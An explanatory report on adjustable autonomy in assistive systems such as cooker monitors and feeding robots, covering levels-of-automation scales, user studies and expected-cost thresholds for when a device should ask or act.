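# Adjustable autonomy in assistive systems: setting how far a system may act without asking

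## What levels of automation are and what it means to adjust them

Adjustable autonomy is a design that lets someone change, during use, which decisions a machine makes and which a person makes. The idea comes from aircraft cockpits and remote-controlled robots, and has since spread to assistive systems. These are equipment that helps people with a disability, an illness or the effects of old age in daily life, such as feeding robots, powered wheelchairs and home monitors. An assistive system may suggest an action, ask before acting, or act alone. Its initiative level is the setting that determines how far it may go on a given step without asking. Its default is the level it has when nobody has chosen one.

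A cooker monitor might have a heat sensor, a motion sensor, a speaker and a switch in the cooker's power supply. Its initiative level determines what it does when a pan has been on high heat for some time and the motion sensor has detected nobody in the kitchen. At a low level, it sounds a warning and leaves the rest to the person. At a middle level, it asks whether to switch off the heat and waits for a yes. At a high level, it switches off the heat without asking.

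The pan and the danger are the same in all three cases, but the outcome differs when nobody responds. The pan stays hot after a warning or a question, while under the high setting it cools. A monitor that acts alone will sometimes switch off the heat under a stew that the cook left simmering on purpose, which a monitor that only warns cannot do.

### The ten levels

A level of automation is a position on a scale that runs from the person doing everything to the machine deciding and acting alone. The scale that most later writers start from comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which is about the remote control of underwater vehicles. Sheridan shortened the wording in 1992, and Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) reprints the short version. The table puts that version in plain words and adds what a cooker monitor would do at each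 level.

| Level | What the machine does | The cooker monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Is switched off |
| 2 | Lists every possible action | Shows "leave on, turn down, switch off, phone someone" |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Shows "turn down, switch off" |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Shows "switch off" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Asks, and cuts the power after a yes |
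| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Announces a countdown, then cuts the power |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Cuts the power and announces it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Cuts the power and keeps a log for anyone who looks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Cuts the power and reports only what its software ranks as serious |
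| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Cuts the power and blocks attempts to restore it |

From level 6 up, the machine no longer needs human approval to act. Inagaki likewise holds that the human has the final say up to level 5, but that this is no longer assured from level 6. From level 8 up, the machine no longer routinely reports what it has done.

For assistive systems, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because the system stops treating no answer as a refusal and starts treating it as consent. A veto is useful only to a person who can hear the announcement, understand it and reach the button in time. If a cook has fallen asleep, or needs longer than the countdown to cross the room, level 6 is effectively the same as level 7.

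The numbered levels are a ranking, and even specialists must use judgement to place a system, so two people may rank the same device differently. Inagaki describes a collision-avoidance system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up and takes over the controls if the pilot does nothing. He puts it at level 6 because he treats the warning as the pilot's chance to stop the computer from taking over. One could argue for level 7, since the warning tells the pilot to fly differently and does not invite a veto of the computer's plan.

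The scale also has a gap in how it treats monitoring. A monitor that only sounds an alarm about a hot pan proposes no action, so on a strict reading it belongs at level 1, the same level as a monitor that is switched off. Yet it has taken over a good deal of work, since nobody has to stand in the kitchen and watch the pan.

### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can combine four different levels.

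For the cooker monitor, acquiring information means reading the heat and motion sensors. This stage is highly automated at every setting because the sensors run whether or not anyone is paying attention. High automation can include withholding information. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during take-off, when some aircraft keep the fire bell silent until the plane has climbed to about 400 feet, to avoid distracting the crew. A cooker monitor that ignores short bursts of heat while someone stands at the hob filters information in the same way, and whoever configures it should know this.

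Analysing the information means drawing a conclusion from the readings, for instance that nobody is attending the pan. A simple monitor displays the temperature and leaves the cook to draw the conclusion, while a more elaborate one infers it from temperature, time and movement.

Choosing an action means deciding whether to warn, turn the heat down or cut the power. People usually mean this stage when they talk about how autonomous a device is, and the monitor's warn, ask or act setting mostly adjusts its level of automation here.

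Carrying out the action depends on hardware. Airliners have a system that detects an approaching aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. Inagaki puts it at level 4 for this stage because it has no mechanism for flying the manoeuvre. Similarly, a cooker monitor with no switch to cut the cooker's power can only advise, whatever its settings.

The alarm-only monitor can now be described as high on the first two stages and low on the last two. A committee of the US National Research Council recommended much the same profile for air traffic control, with highly automated sensing and analysis but most decisions left to human controllers. The US Federal Aviation Administration turned the principle into a rule in *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of its design standard. Under that rule, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred action when uncertainty and risk are high.

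The rule cannot be applied unchanged to a kitchen, because it depends on an operator being at the desk to receive the suggestion, and the cooker monitor is most useful when the cook has left the room. If the monitor only makes a suggestion then, the pan stays on the heat. Elsewhere, the FAA standard allows automation to overrule a user, with no means of override, when there is too little time for the user to decide. An unattended pan raises a related problem, because there may be plenty of time to decide but nobody present to do it.

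### Fixed, adaptable and adaptive systems

A system with a fixed level of automation treats every user and situation alike. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?*, a driving-simulator study, gives a simple example of the drawback. Participants drove with a low or a high steering gain, which is how sharply the car responds to a turn of the wheel. The high gain took more effort and led to worse lane-keeping on straight stretches, while the low gain did so in curves, so neither setting suited both.

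The same study included two cars that could switch between the gains, and they illustrate the main distinction among adjustable designs. One switched when the driver pressed a button, and the other switched by itself according to where it was on the road. A system is adaptable if a person changes its level, and adaptive if it changes its own level based on what it measures. A photocopier is adaptable, since the user chooses at the panel whether it sorts and staples. A cooker monitor is adaptable if a daughter can switch it from asking to acting after a scare, and adaptive if it makes that change itself when its questions go unanswered for several evenings.

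The vocabulary varies between fields. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, which covers wheeled robots with arms, uses "adjustable autonomy" only for systems whose level humans alone can change, and "mixed-initiative" for those where both human and machine can. In this report, "adjustable autonomy" covers both adaptable and adaptive systems. The mini-review also treats shared control separately, as a way of working together on a task. This report uses "shared control" only for combining the user's command and the machine's command into one movement, as when a wheelchair slightly alters the driver's joystick command to miss a door frame. Such a wheelchair can have a fixed, adaptable or adaptive level of automation.

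An adaptive system needs a trigger to change its level of automation. Inagaki sorts triggers into critical events, measurements of the person, and models that predict the person's state. For the cooker monitor, smoke would be a critical event, and increasingly slow replies to its questions would be a measurement. Events are the easiest to program but reveal little about the individual. Measurements fit the individual better, but some people dislike constant sensing, and a drop in performance shows up only after the person already needed help.

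Whether people or machines should start a change in the level of automation is an old dispute, and the laboratory results that Inagaki collects support both sides. In a 1991 experiment by Hancock, Arthur and Caird, people doing several tasks at once managed one of them more efficiently when they chose when to hand another to the automation. Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that leaving the choice to people was less useful when workload could jump without notice. In 1993 they had found that tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it. This suggests that an adaptable assistive system may fail its user on the very days when a higher level of automation would help. However, these were multitasking experiments in a laboratory, and a person using a cooker at home faces different difficulties.

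Good sensing alone does not make adaptive systems the better choice. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a 2026 synthesis of this research, separates several easily confused claims: that a measurement is credible, that it identifies a mental state, that the state predicts harm, and that the harm justifies stepping in. Each needs its own evidence. For example, a user might reply slowly to a cooker monitor because they are confused or because they left their phone in a coat pocket. According to the FAA standard, studies show that users prefer to be in control, and the level of automation should not change unexpectedly or when the user does not want help.

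### Control over the level itself

Adjusting a level is a separate decision from those the level governs. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) describes a system built on this separation, which let one person run two small mobile robots from a laptop. The operator picked a robot's mode, which the paper calls meta-level control, and the robot had some freedom within that mode. There were five modes. A dormant robot did nothing. Under intelligent teleoperation, the operator steered with a joystick while the robot resisted moves towards obstacles, giving way if the operator persisted. In the waypoint mode, the operator marked points for the robot to drive to. In the goal-biased mode, the operator marked regions to seek or avoid, and the robot weighed them against its other behaviours. A fully autonomous robot wandered and mapped its surroundings with no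 human input.

On this account, choosing a mode means setting limits on the machine's authority. For example, a daughter who sets a cooker monitor to "ask" is choosing to have a person, rather than the monitor, decide each time whether to turn off the cooker.

Goodrich and colleagues tied the choice of mode to neglect, roughly how long the robot has gone without the operator's attention. A joystick-driven robot can do a great deal while someone is driving it, but fails almost as soon as the driver turns away. A fully autonomous robot does less, but keeps working without attention. The waypoint and goal-biased modes lie in between. The curves they drew of this were reasoned expectations, and the paper proposes experiments to test them. The argument still fits the kitchen well, because a monitor that depends on the cook's answers becomes less useful the more often the cook leaves the room.

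They also asked who may start the automation and who may end it. Some automation runs until a person stops it, while some ends by itself once a defined job is done and has to make its limits known and indicate clearly that it has stopped. This matters for safety in a cooker monitor, because if it stops after a set period without signalling, the cook may walk away believing the pan is still monitored.

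A person can share control over the level with the machine. Goodrich and colleagues describe an interface program that changes the robot's autonomy level when it detects that the operator's workload has moved outside a set range. One product can therefore be both adaptable and adaptive, with a person setting the range within which the machine may change its own level. *Let Me Take Over*, a 2021 paper on human control of such systems, lists what a designer must specify: which aspect of autonomy varies, who varies it, whether it changes in steps or continuously, whether the change is meant to prevent a problem or correct one, and at what point in the system's life it happens.

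### A scale for robots

Sheridan and Verplank's wording suits a computer that offers options and executes one better than it suits a robot arm, which has to perceive, plan and move all the time. Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers proposed a ten-level scale for robots that work with people in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). They define autonomy by how far a robot can sense its surroundings, plan and act towards a goal without outside control. The levels run from manual work to full autonomy, and for each one they record whether the human, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting.

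Some intermediate levels of Beer and colleagues' scale are useful for describing care equipment. In assisted teleoperation, the person drives and the robot steps in when needed, for example to steer away from an obstacle. In "shared control with human initiative", the robot does the sensing, planning and acting while the person watches and may intervene with new goals. In "shared control with robot initiative", the robot asks for help when it is stuck. Beer and colleagues use "shared control" more loosely than this report does; the wheelchair that modifies a joystick command comes closest to their assisted teleoperation. The scale adds little for a cooker monitor, whose only physical act is to open a switch, but it distinguishes between feeding robots that Sheridan and Verplank's scale would put at the same level.

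In January 2026, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* described a kitchen robot with three configurable levels of automation. Users command it through eye-tracking and electrical signals from the brain. At the first level, they steer the robot and order each action. At the second, they pick a landmark and the robot drives there. At the third, they choose a food or drink and the robot does the rest. The study labels this third level full automation, which obscures the user's role in deciding what to have.

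### The objection to a single scale

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the one-dimensional scale misleads designers because it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He uses two axes instead, one for automation and one for human control, and wants designs for complex, poorly understood tasks to be high on both. He makes exceptions for airbags and pacemakers, which have to act too fast for human control, and for activities like playing the piano or baking for pleasure, where people want little automation. He also reports Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

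Two cooker monitors might both cut the power after a countdown. On the first, the maker has fixed the length of the countdown and nothing displays it. On the second, the cook chooses the length, sees the seconds run, and can cancel the shut-off or restore the heat with one button. Both are at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Shneiderman is right to separate them on his two axes, because any cook would notice the difference.

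Control and automation can both increase across a whole device, but there can still be a trade-off between them at a single step. When the cook's choice is to keep the heat on and the monitor's setting is to turn it off, one must override the other. One of Shneiderman's own examples, the self-cleaning oven, deliberately takes a choice away from the owner by locking its door above 600 degrees Fahrenheit.

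Shneiderman extends his complaint to the four-stage model, which he thinks adds refinement but keeps full automation as the underlying goal. This is hard to reconcile with what Parasuraman and colleagues wrote. They offer the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, judging first by the effects on human performance and then by reliability and the severity of the consequences. None of these criteria favours full automation. Within each stage, however, the model still uses a single scale from manual to automatic, so it would give the two countdown monitors identical profiles.

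The model lets a therapist or installer describe a device precisely and see that its level of sensing can be raised without raising its level of action. It does not specify who may choose the level or who is responsible for the result. David Kaber, an engineer who has studied these frameworks, lists the failure to identify responsibility for outcomes among the weaknesses of levels of automation in general, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in medical care, proposes to fill the gap by recording, alongside what the robot and its software can do, who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable. For a cooker monitor, that record would name the person who chose the level and the person who can turn the heat back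 on. If a relative chose the level for a user with dementia, the record would also have to cover whether the user had decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to understand, retain, weigh and communicate what the choice required at the time.

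## Deciding which steps get a setting of their own

To feed someone, a person or robot has to choose a piece of food, pick it up, judge when the diner is ready and bring the food to the diner's mouth. Each of these steps involves sensing, analysis, choice and action, so the four-stage model alone does not tell an installer how to set up a feeding robot for a particular diner. The installer also has to decide which steps need their own initiative level and which should work the same way for everyone.

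### Why one dial is too coarse

A single dial gives every step the same initiative level. Suppose a cooker monitor can cut the power and restore it, and a daughter sets its only dial to "act" because her father falls asleep while cooking. The monitor will then also restore the power by itself whenever its motion sensor detects movement in the kitchen. Cutting the power by mistake spoils a stew, but restoring it because the cat walked past could start a fire. With separate settings, the daughter could let the monitor cut the power without asking and leave restoring it to a person.

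A single autonomy setting would not capture what users want either. When Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a feeding robot for *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, one participant wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except the speed. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people with limited mobility about feeding robots. One would let the robot choose the bites when eating in company, while another said that pressing a switch and then waiting would feel like losing control. Workers' expectations vary too. In the interviews for *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, their expectations for gathering information, analysing it and making decisions covered every level of automation, with the lowest average in care work.

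One setting can be enough when the task is a single movement. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), participants used a dial to set how much a robot assisted them towards a goal, and could change it during a trial. One setting may not be enough for a meal, which involves decisions about taste, timing and the angle of a fork.

### Four questions to ask of each step

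The first task is to list the steps in the order they happen. Two actions should be listed separately if a user might reasonably want to do one and leave the other to the machine. Karim, Nanavati and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics*, found that locating the plate, which looks like one step, can be divided this way. They showed simulated videos to one man with quadriplegia, who preferred to move the arm roughly into place and let the robot centre itself. He said he would use that arrangement "99% of the time", but would rather do the whole job himself if the robot took more than 30 seconds to take over. One man's opinion of a video is not enough to set a default for anybody else, but it is a good reason to list rough and fine positioning separately.

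The installer then asks who knows best at each step. Only the diner knows whether they are about to speak, and a camera that looks for an open mouth can mistake talking for readiness to eat. Two of Jenamani's co-authors need help with eating, and to avoid this mistake in company, one of them wanted a personal gesture, holding the mouth open for longer than speech requires. But software may judge the best angle for spearing a piece of melon as well as the diner can.

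Whether a step gets its own setting also depends on how serious an error would be and whether anyone can undo it. A feeding robot that misses a strawberry can try again. Failures nearer the face are worse. *Physically Assistive Robots*, a systematic review by Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023), lists choking and cuts among the possible results.

People also want more say when more is at stake. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 adults aged 18 to 34 to rank four kinds of household robot for different tasks. For watering plants and fetching the post, most preferred autonomous robots. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication, they ranked a robot they would control remotely first and a fully autonomous one last. The respondents came from an American university, had little experience with robots and were not recruited for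 having a disability. The survey compared whole tasks, so applying its result to the steps within a task is an inference.

The last question is how much effort input takes. A tap on a screen is trivial for one person and tiring for another. Some of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants controlled their devices by sipping and puffing on a tube, and others pressed a button with their head. One participant, who had access to a similar arm without automation, estimated that steering a piece of fruit to his mouth would take about 45 minutes, while trials in the experiment averaged a minute and a half.

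A step should be adjustable if the answers differ between users or between meals, and if every option is acceptably safe. Otherwise, it should be fixed as either the person's decision or the machine's. The table applies the questions to a feeding robot.

| Step | Who knows best | Cost of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Input from the user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the food | The diner | An unwanted mouthful | Yes, by leaving it on the fork | A selection for each bite | Adjustable |
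| Picking it up | Diner or robot, depending on the food | A missed or dropped piece | Usually, with another try | A choice of fork angle | Adjustable |
| Timing the approach | The diner | A fork arriving in mid-sentence or during a cough | Partly, if the robot backs away | A signal, which is hard to speak while chewing | Adjustable |
| Transfer to the mouth | The diner for comfort, the robot for exact position | Discomfort, a cut or choking | Not always | A choice of approach | Adjustable within fixed limits |
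| Stopping | Anyone who sees trouble | Possible injury if the robot does not stop | Not always | One easy action | Fixed and always available |

### The University of Washington experiment

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separately automated how a feeding robot picked up food, when it approached the diner and how it brought the food to the mouth. The robot was an arm with a camera on its wrist and a force sensor on its fork. The diner always chose which piece of fruit to eat. Either the robot or the diner then chose whether to pick it up with a vertical or a tilted fork. For timing, the robot approached either when it detected an open mouth or when the diner told it to. For the transfer to the mouth, either the robot or the diner chose between a horizontal and a tilted approach.

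In the low-autonomy mode, the diner made all three decisions. In each of the three partial modes, the robot made one of them instead. The robot planned and carried out the movements in every mode, so even with low autonomy the diner had far less to do than if they had steered the arm.

Ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, took part in person. Eight more, aged 25 to 77, watched videos of an actor using the robot. The study had seven trials, one with low autonomy and two with each partial mode. The second trial in each partial mode included a deliberate error, from which the robot always recovered after one try. After each trial, participants rated their control over the meal, the effort compared with full autonomy, and their willingness to use the robot every day at that level of effort.

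The ratings showed no statistically significant preference among the autonomy levels. Participants tended to rate trials without errors higher, and they agreed that low autonomy took more effort than the fully autonomous feeding they had tried earlier. Automating one step did not reduce that effort, likely because the diner still had to follow the process and answer the remaining questions. One participant disliked having the robot "do step by step" and just wanted it to fetch the food. If people tire because of the interruptions, removing one question out of several will help little, and it may be better to automate neighbouring steps together. The experiment cannot test this, because no trial automated exactly two of the three steps.

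Six of the ten in-person participants had greater mobility limitations than the other four, and these six gave significantly higher ratings on the autonomy items. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no significant interaction between mobility and autonomy level, so they had no evidence that the gap between the two groups depended on which mode people were rating. The same six people also rated the robot as more useful overall, and may have had more to gain from any version of it. In their review, Nanavati and colleagues describe the higher ratings as a preference for higher levels of autonomy, which is a broader claim than the result supports.

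On average, participants said they would tolerate error rates of about 30% for picking up food and 25% for transfer in exchange for more autonomy. The lower figure for transfer fits its higher stakes, but the gap is small, and people answered after seeing staged errors with quick recoveries. The 25% figure therefore doesn't show that they would accept being jabbed that often. The staged timing error was a five-second delay after the mouth opened, and no participant noticed it, so the experiment reveals little about tolerance for bad timing.

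### What ten people can show

The lack of a significant preference proves little. Suppose ten people each pick a favourite from two modes. If users in general had no preference, a split of 8 to 2 or wider would occur about 11% of the time and a split of 9 to 1 or wider about 2%, so only 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 counts as significant at the usual 5% threshold. If four in five users in general preferred one mode, ten people would produce a split that wide only about 38% of the time, so the experiment would usually miss a strong preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed ratings, which carry more information than votes, but the same difficulty applies.

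A study of ten people can still reveal a large, consistent difference. In a companion study with the same participants, people eating alone rated voice control significantly above a touchscreen or switch interface on most questions, but the preference mostly reversed when a caregiver was at the table. If the autonomy levels had mattered as much and in the same direction for everyone, the study that tested them would probably have detected it. Individuals may still have had strong preferences that cancelled out in the average, which would be a reason to provide separate settings.

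The study design had other limits. The trial with an error always followed the trial without one, so fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tuned the robot so that the diner's own choices of fork angle would succeed. At home, people sometimes choose badly, so the low-autonomy mode would have errors too.

### How other assistive robots divide the work

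Nanavati and colleagues screened 1,981 papers and reviewed the 87 that tested mobile robots or robot arms meant to help people with disabilities or older adults. Half of the 87 involved no participants with disabilities. Most offered only one level of autonomy, and most did not explain why that level suited the task and the people.

The users' impairments largely determine which part of the work a robot takes over. Robots for blind people sense the surroundings, while robots for people with motor impairments do the reaching and carrying. The division of work also depends on users' preferences. Some guide robots for blind people plan a route and follow it. Others steer while the user pushes, let the user choose the turn at a junction, or only suggest a direction. Across the studies, users often wanted to set the goal, such as the next bite or the destination, and some also wanted to control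 the timing or the route. Users also wanted to be able to stop the robot at any time.

More recent systems offer finer settings. Jenamani and colleagues gave the pick-up step of their feeding robot separate settings for its speed, how long it waits before continuing unprompted, and whether it asks the user to confirm. People they interviewed had made 46 types of request, from faster movement to less intrusive behaviour in company. The researchers judged that their robot could meet 36 of these, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier systems. The two co-authors who need help with eating then each used it at home for three meals. This shows that people ask for settings at particular steps and can use them, but the researchers did not compare how useful the settings were at different steps.

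Researchers also continue to work on single steps. *WAFFLE* (2025) covers only timing, using a wearable device to estimate when the diner is ready for a bite. Combining the steps is harder. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), building a system that supports both eating in company and individual customisation, for many kinds of user and setting, is an open challenge.

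### What should stay fixed

An emergency stop should work at every initiative level, and no preference menu should be able to disable it. The user can, however, choose where the button goes. In *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021), participants chose whether to hold the stop button or have it on a table beside them. Someone who cannot press a button needs another way to stop the robot, and the installer should test it with that person before the first meal.

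A force limit stops the robot when it pushes too hard. The robot in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) aborted its movement above 3 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams. One limit for the whole meal can be as crude as one autonomy dial, because a fork must push harder into a carrot than it should ever push against a face. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues gave a later robot, which one man used at home, limits of 1 newton near the face, about 50 when picking up food and 4 otherwise. The limit can therefore vary by step without being adjustable through the everyday settings.

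Fixed limits can also narrow an adjustable setting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' fast mode moved the arm's joints four times as quickly as the slow mode for most of the meal, but only twice as quickly on the approach to the face. Jenamani and colleagues' software rejects any requested value outside a permitted range. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a study of robots for feeding and meal preparation, left the version without constraints out of the trials with sharp tools.

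A fixed limit can still differ from one user to the next. Jenamani and colleagues fit their robot's expected zone for the head to each person's range of movement. A limit that suits a diner who sits still might constantly stop the robot for someone with spasms, who could go hungry as a result. An installer can set such a limit for each person and leave it off the menu the person uses at dinner.

### Too many settings

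In their review, Nanavati and colleagues advise offering as many levels of autonomy as possible. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five steps with three levels each allow 243 combinations, which is more than anyone can try, especially a person for whom every selection takes effort.

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, measured that effort with ten adults with paralysis. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. In one method, they compared pairs of configurations. The full set had 153 comparisons, and participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

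A questionnaire that asked directly for a level in each of seven situations took just over four minutes. Commenting freely, in speech or text, took just over six, but people found it less mentally and physically demanding. A language model then turned the comments into rules for the robot. People could answer direct questions about the same three settings in a few minutes, so the main problem was the slow method. But these participants scored almost perfectly on communication and social cognition, and they gave their preferences in one session about one simple task. Someone with memory problems might not manage even the short questionnaire.

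An installer can offer fewer settings without returning to a single dial. If two neighbouring steps get the same answers to all four questions, one setting can cover both. If the user has no interest in a choice, the machine can make it within the fixed limits. The man who used Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues' robot at home liked adjusting the arm's positions. But when the researchers discussed letting him customise the robot's model of surrounding obstacles, he answered, "Totally automate that." For a diner who does not care about fork angles, the settings menu could leave them out and keep the choice of food, the timing and the speed.

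## Turning a setting into a rule for acting, asking or waiting

Even with a setting for each step, the software needs a rule for selecting whether to do nothing, ask or act on the current evidence. If a daughter sets her father's cooker monitor to "ask", she has not specified how likely it must be that he has left the pan unattended before the monitor interrupts him. The monitor would be a nuisance if it asked about every hot pan, but it would often ask too late if it waited for conclusive evidence.

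*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes such a rule for LookOut, a program that helped people turn emails into calendar appointments. When someone opened an email, a classifier estimated from the text how likely the reader was to want the calendar. It had been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the reader wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the reader to correct.

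### Three costs and two thresholds

Horvitz gives each outcome a value, weights each value by the outcome's probability, and selects the response with the highest expected value. The calculation is simpler with losses instead of values, if the right response has a loss of zero.

For the cooker monitor, let p be the probability that the cooker needs switching off. Let F be the loss from cutting the power when the cook is minding the pan, M the loss from leaving it on when nobody is, and q the loss from asking.

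| Response | Expected cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Act | (1 − p)F | Acting does harm only if the pan was fine |
| Do nothing | pM | Doing nothing does harm only if the pan needed switching off |
| Ask | q | The reply settles the matter, so the only cost is the interruption |

Asking costs less than doing nothing when q < pM, which means p > q/M. It costs less than acting when q < (1 − p)F, which means p < 1 − q/F. So the monitor should ask when

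q/M < p < 1 − q/F.

Some value of p satisfies this only if q/M is smaller than 1 − q/F, which rearranges to q < FM/(F + M). If q is larger than that, the monitor should never ask. It should act when p is above F/(F + M), the point where acting and doing nothing have the same expected loss, and otherwise leave the pan alone.

Horvitz's version is slightly more general because the penalty for asking a question can depend on whether the user wanted the help. Both versions are for choices between separate options. Wheelchairs that blend their own steering with the driver's input need a different kind of rule.

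### The cooker monitor with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that asking one question counts as one unit of harm (q = 1), that cutting the power under a stew is as bad as four questions (F = 4), and that leaving an abandoned pan on the heat is as bad as twenty on average (M = 20).

The monitor should then ask when p is between 1/20 (0.05) and 1 − 1/4 (0.75). Below that range it should do nothing, and above it, it should cut the power. At p = 0.5, for instance, the average loss is 10 for doing nothing, 2 for acting and 1 for asking. A monitor that cannot ask should cut the power once p reaches 4/24, or about 0.17.

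The threshold for acting does not depend on M. If the cook lives above a shop full of paint and M is 2,000 instead of 20, the monitor should start asking at p = 0.0005, but it still should not act without asking until p reaches 0.75. That looks reckless, and it follows from assuming that every question gets a prompt and correct reply. If asking always prevents the fire, a worse fire is no reason to skip the question.

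The harm from acting wrongly or failing to act also depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a missed chance to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. In the kitchen, a pan of hot oil has a higher M than a pan of soup. A monitor that cannot tell them apart must use the same M for both.

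### What a user's setting changes

LookOut's users could adjust the rule by entering their own values for the outcomes, from which the program calculated the thresholds for asking and acting, or by setting those thresholds directly. Few cooks would want to enter numbers for either, but every option in a settings menu has to translate into outcome values or thresholds.

If a cook says "ask me less often" because he wants to be left in peace, the installer should raise the threshold for asking and leave the threshold for acting where it was. Raising q from 1 to 3 would also reduce the questions, since the monitor would ask only when p is between 0.15 and 0.25. But it would then cut the power once p reaches 0.25 instead of 0.75, so it would interfere on much weaker evidence.

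Software can also estimate q. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a feeding robot that can ask the diner how to pick up an unfamiliar food. The robot compares a pessimistic estimate for its best method with an optimistic estimate for the runner-up. It asks if the optimistic estimate is higher by more than the scaled burden it predicts for the question. To predict that burden, the researchers had 106 people rate the effort of answering questions that interrupted other tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.40 for 14 people with mobility limitations and three occupational therapists simulating such limitations, and 0.36 for 89 people without limitations.

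This small difference went with a large change in behaviour. In simulations, the robot asked questions about 87% of foods when its predictions were based on ratings from people without limitations, and its average success per attempt was 0.67. With ratings from people with limitations, it asked questions about only 33% of foods and its success fell to 0.34, close to the 0.29 of a robot that never asked. The rule was meant to spare disabled diners from questions, but the robot also failed more often when it asked less. Each figure averages only three runs, and the researchers tuned the rule separately for each group, so the ratings alone may not explain the whole gap.

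Banerjee and colleagues also tried the robot with 19 people, only one of whom had a mobility limitation. Asking selectively raised success by 26% over never asking, and added 47% less burden than always asking. The participant with a mobility limitation, who has multiple sclerosis, rated the effort as low whichever method the robot used. The researchers suggest that someone who often asks for help in daily life may find a robot's questions less burdensome. So a group average is a poor substitute for asking the person how much they mind questions.

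Setting the thresholds directly avoids putting a number on annoyance, but Horvitz notes that any threshold implies a judgement of how bad each outcome is. An installer can work backwards from the threshold to check that judgement. With q = 1, a threshold for acting of 0.95 implies F = 20, which makes a spoiled stew as bad as an abandoned pan. If the cook disagrees that the two are equally bad, the threshold is wrong.

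No finite F can represent the setting "never act without asking". When q is above zero, the threshold for acting stays below 1, so a monitor with a high F would still act alone if p were high enough. The setting therefore has to be a limit that the calculation cannot override. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that start helping unprompted, treats permission this way, keeping it in a separate record that only explicit consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter. If a cook has said yes to switching off ten times in a row, the monitor can raise its estimate of p, but it has not gained permission to skip the question.

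*Vision* (2026), a paper on home assistants, proposes a looser rule. Its imagined assistant adjusts the lights without asking once it has repeatedly observed the user's preference in the same context, but only suggests the change in a new situation. That seems reasonable for lights, where the user can correct a mistake by walking to the switch. The stricter approach is safer for a cooker, because habit is weak evidence that someone has agreed to give up a decision.

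### What silence should mean

So far every question has had a reply. Now suppose that 30% get none, whether or not the pan needs switching off. The designer has to choose what the monitor does when it gets no reply.

If the system does nothing when a question goes unanswered, the expected loss from asking is q plus the expected harm from abandoned pans left on the heat. That is 1 + 0.3 × 20p, or 1 + 6p. The expected loss from acting is 4 − 4p, and the two are equal at p = 0.30. If the system instead acts when a question goes unanswered, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.3 × 4(1 − p), or 2.2 − 1.2p, which equals the expected loss from acting at about p = 0.64.

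| Replies | Do nothing below | Ask between | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question gets one | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 30% get none, and silence means doing nothing | 0.07 | 0.07 and 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% get none, and silence means acting | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.64 | 0.64 |

Under the more cautious reading of silence, the monitor does nothing if its question goes unanswered. The pan then stays on the heat, so asking is itself dangerous, and the monitor should act without asking whenever p is above 0.30. The threshold is much higher if the monitor turns the power off after an unanswered question, so it can ask more often. Under the cautious reading, the severity of the harm also matters, and raising M from 20 to 200 lowers the threshold from 0.30 to about 0.05.

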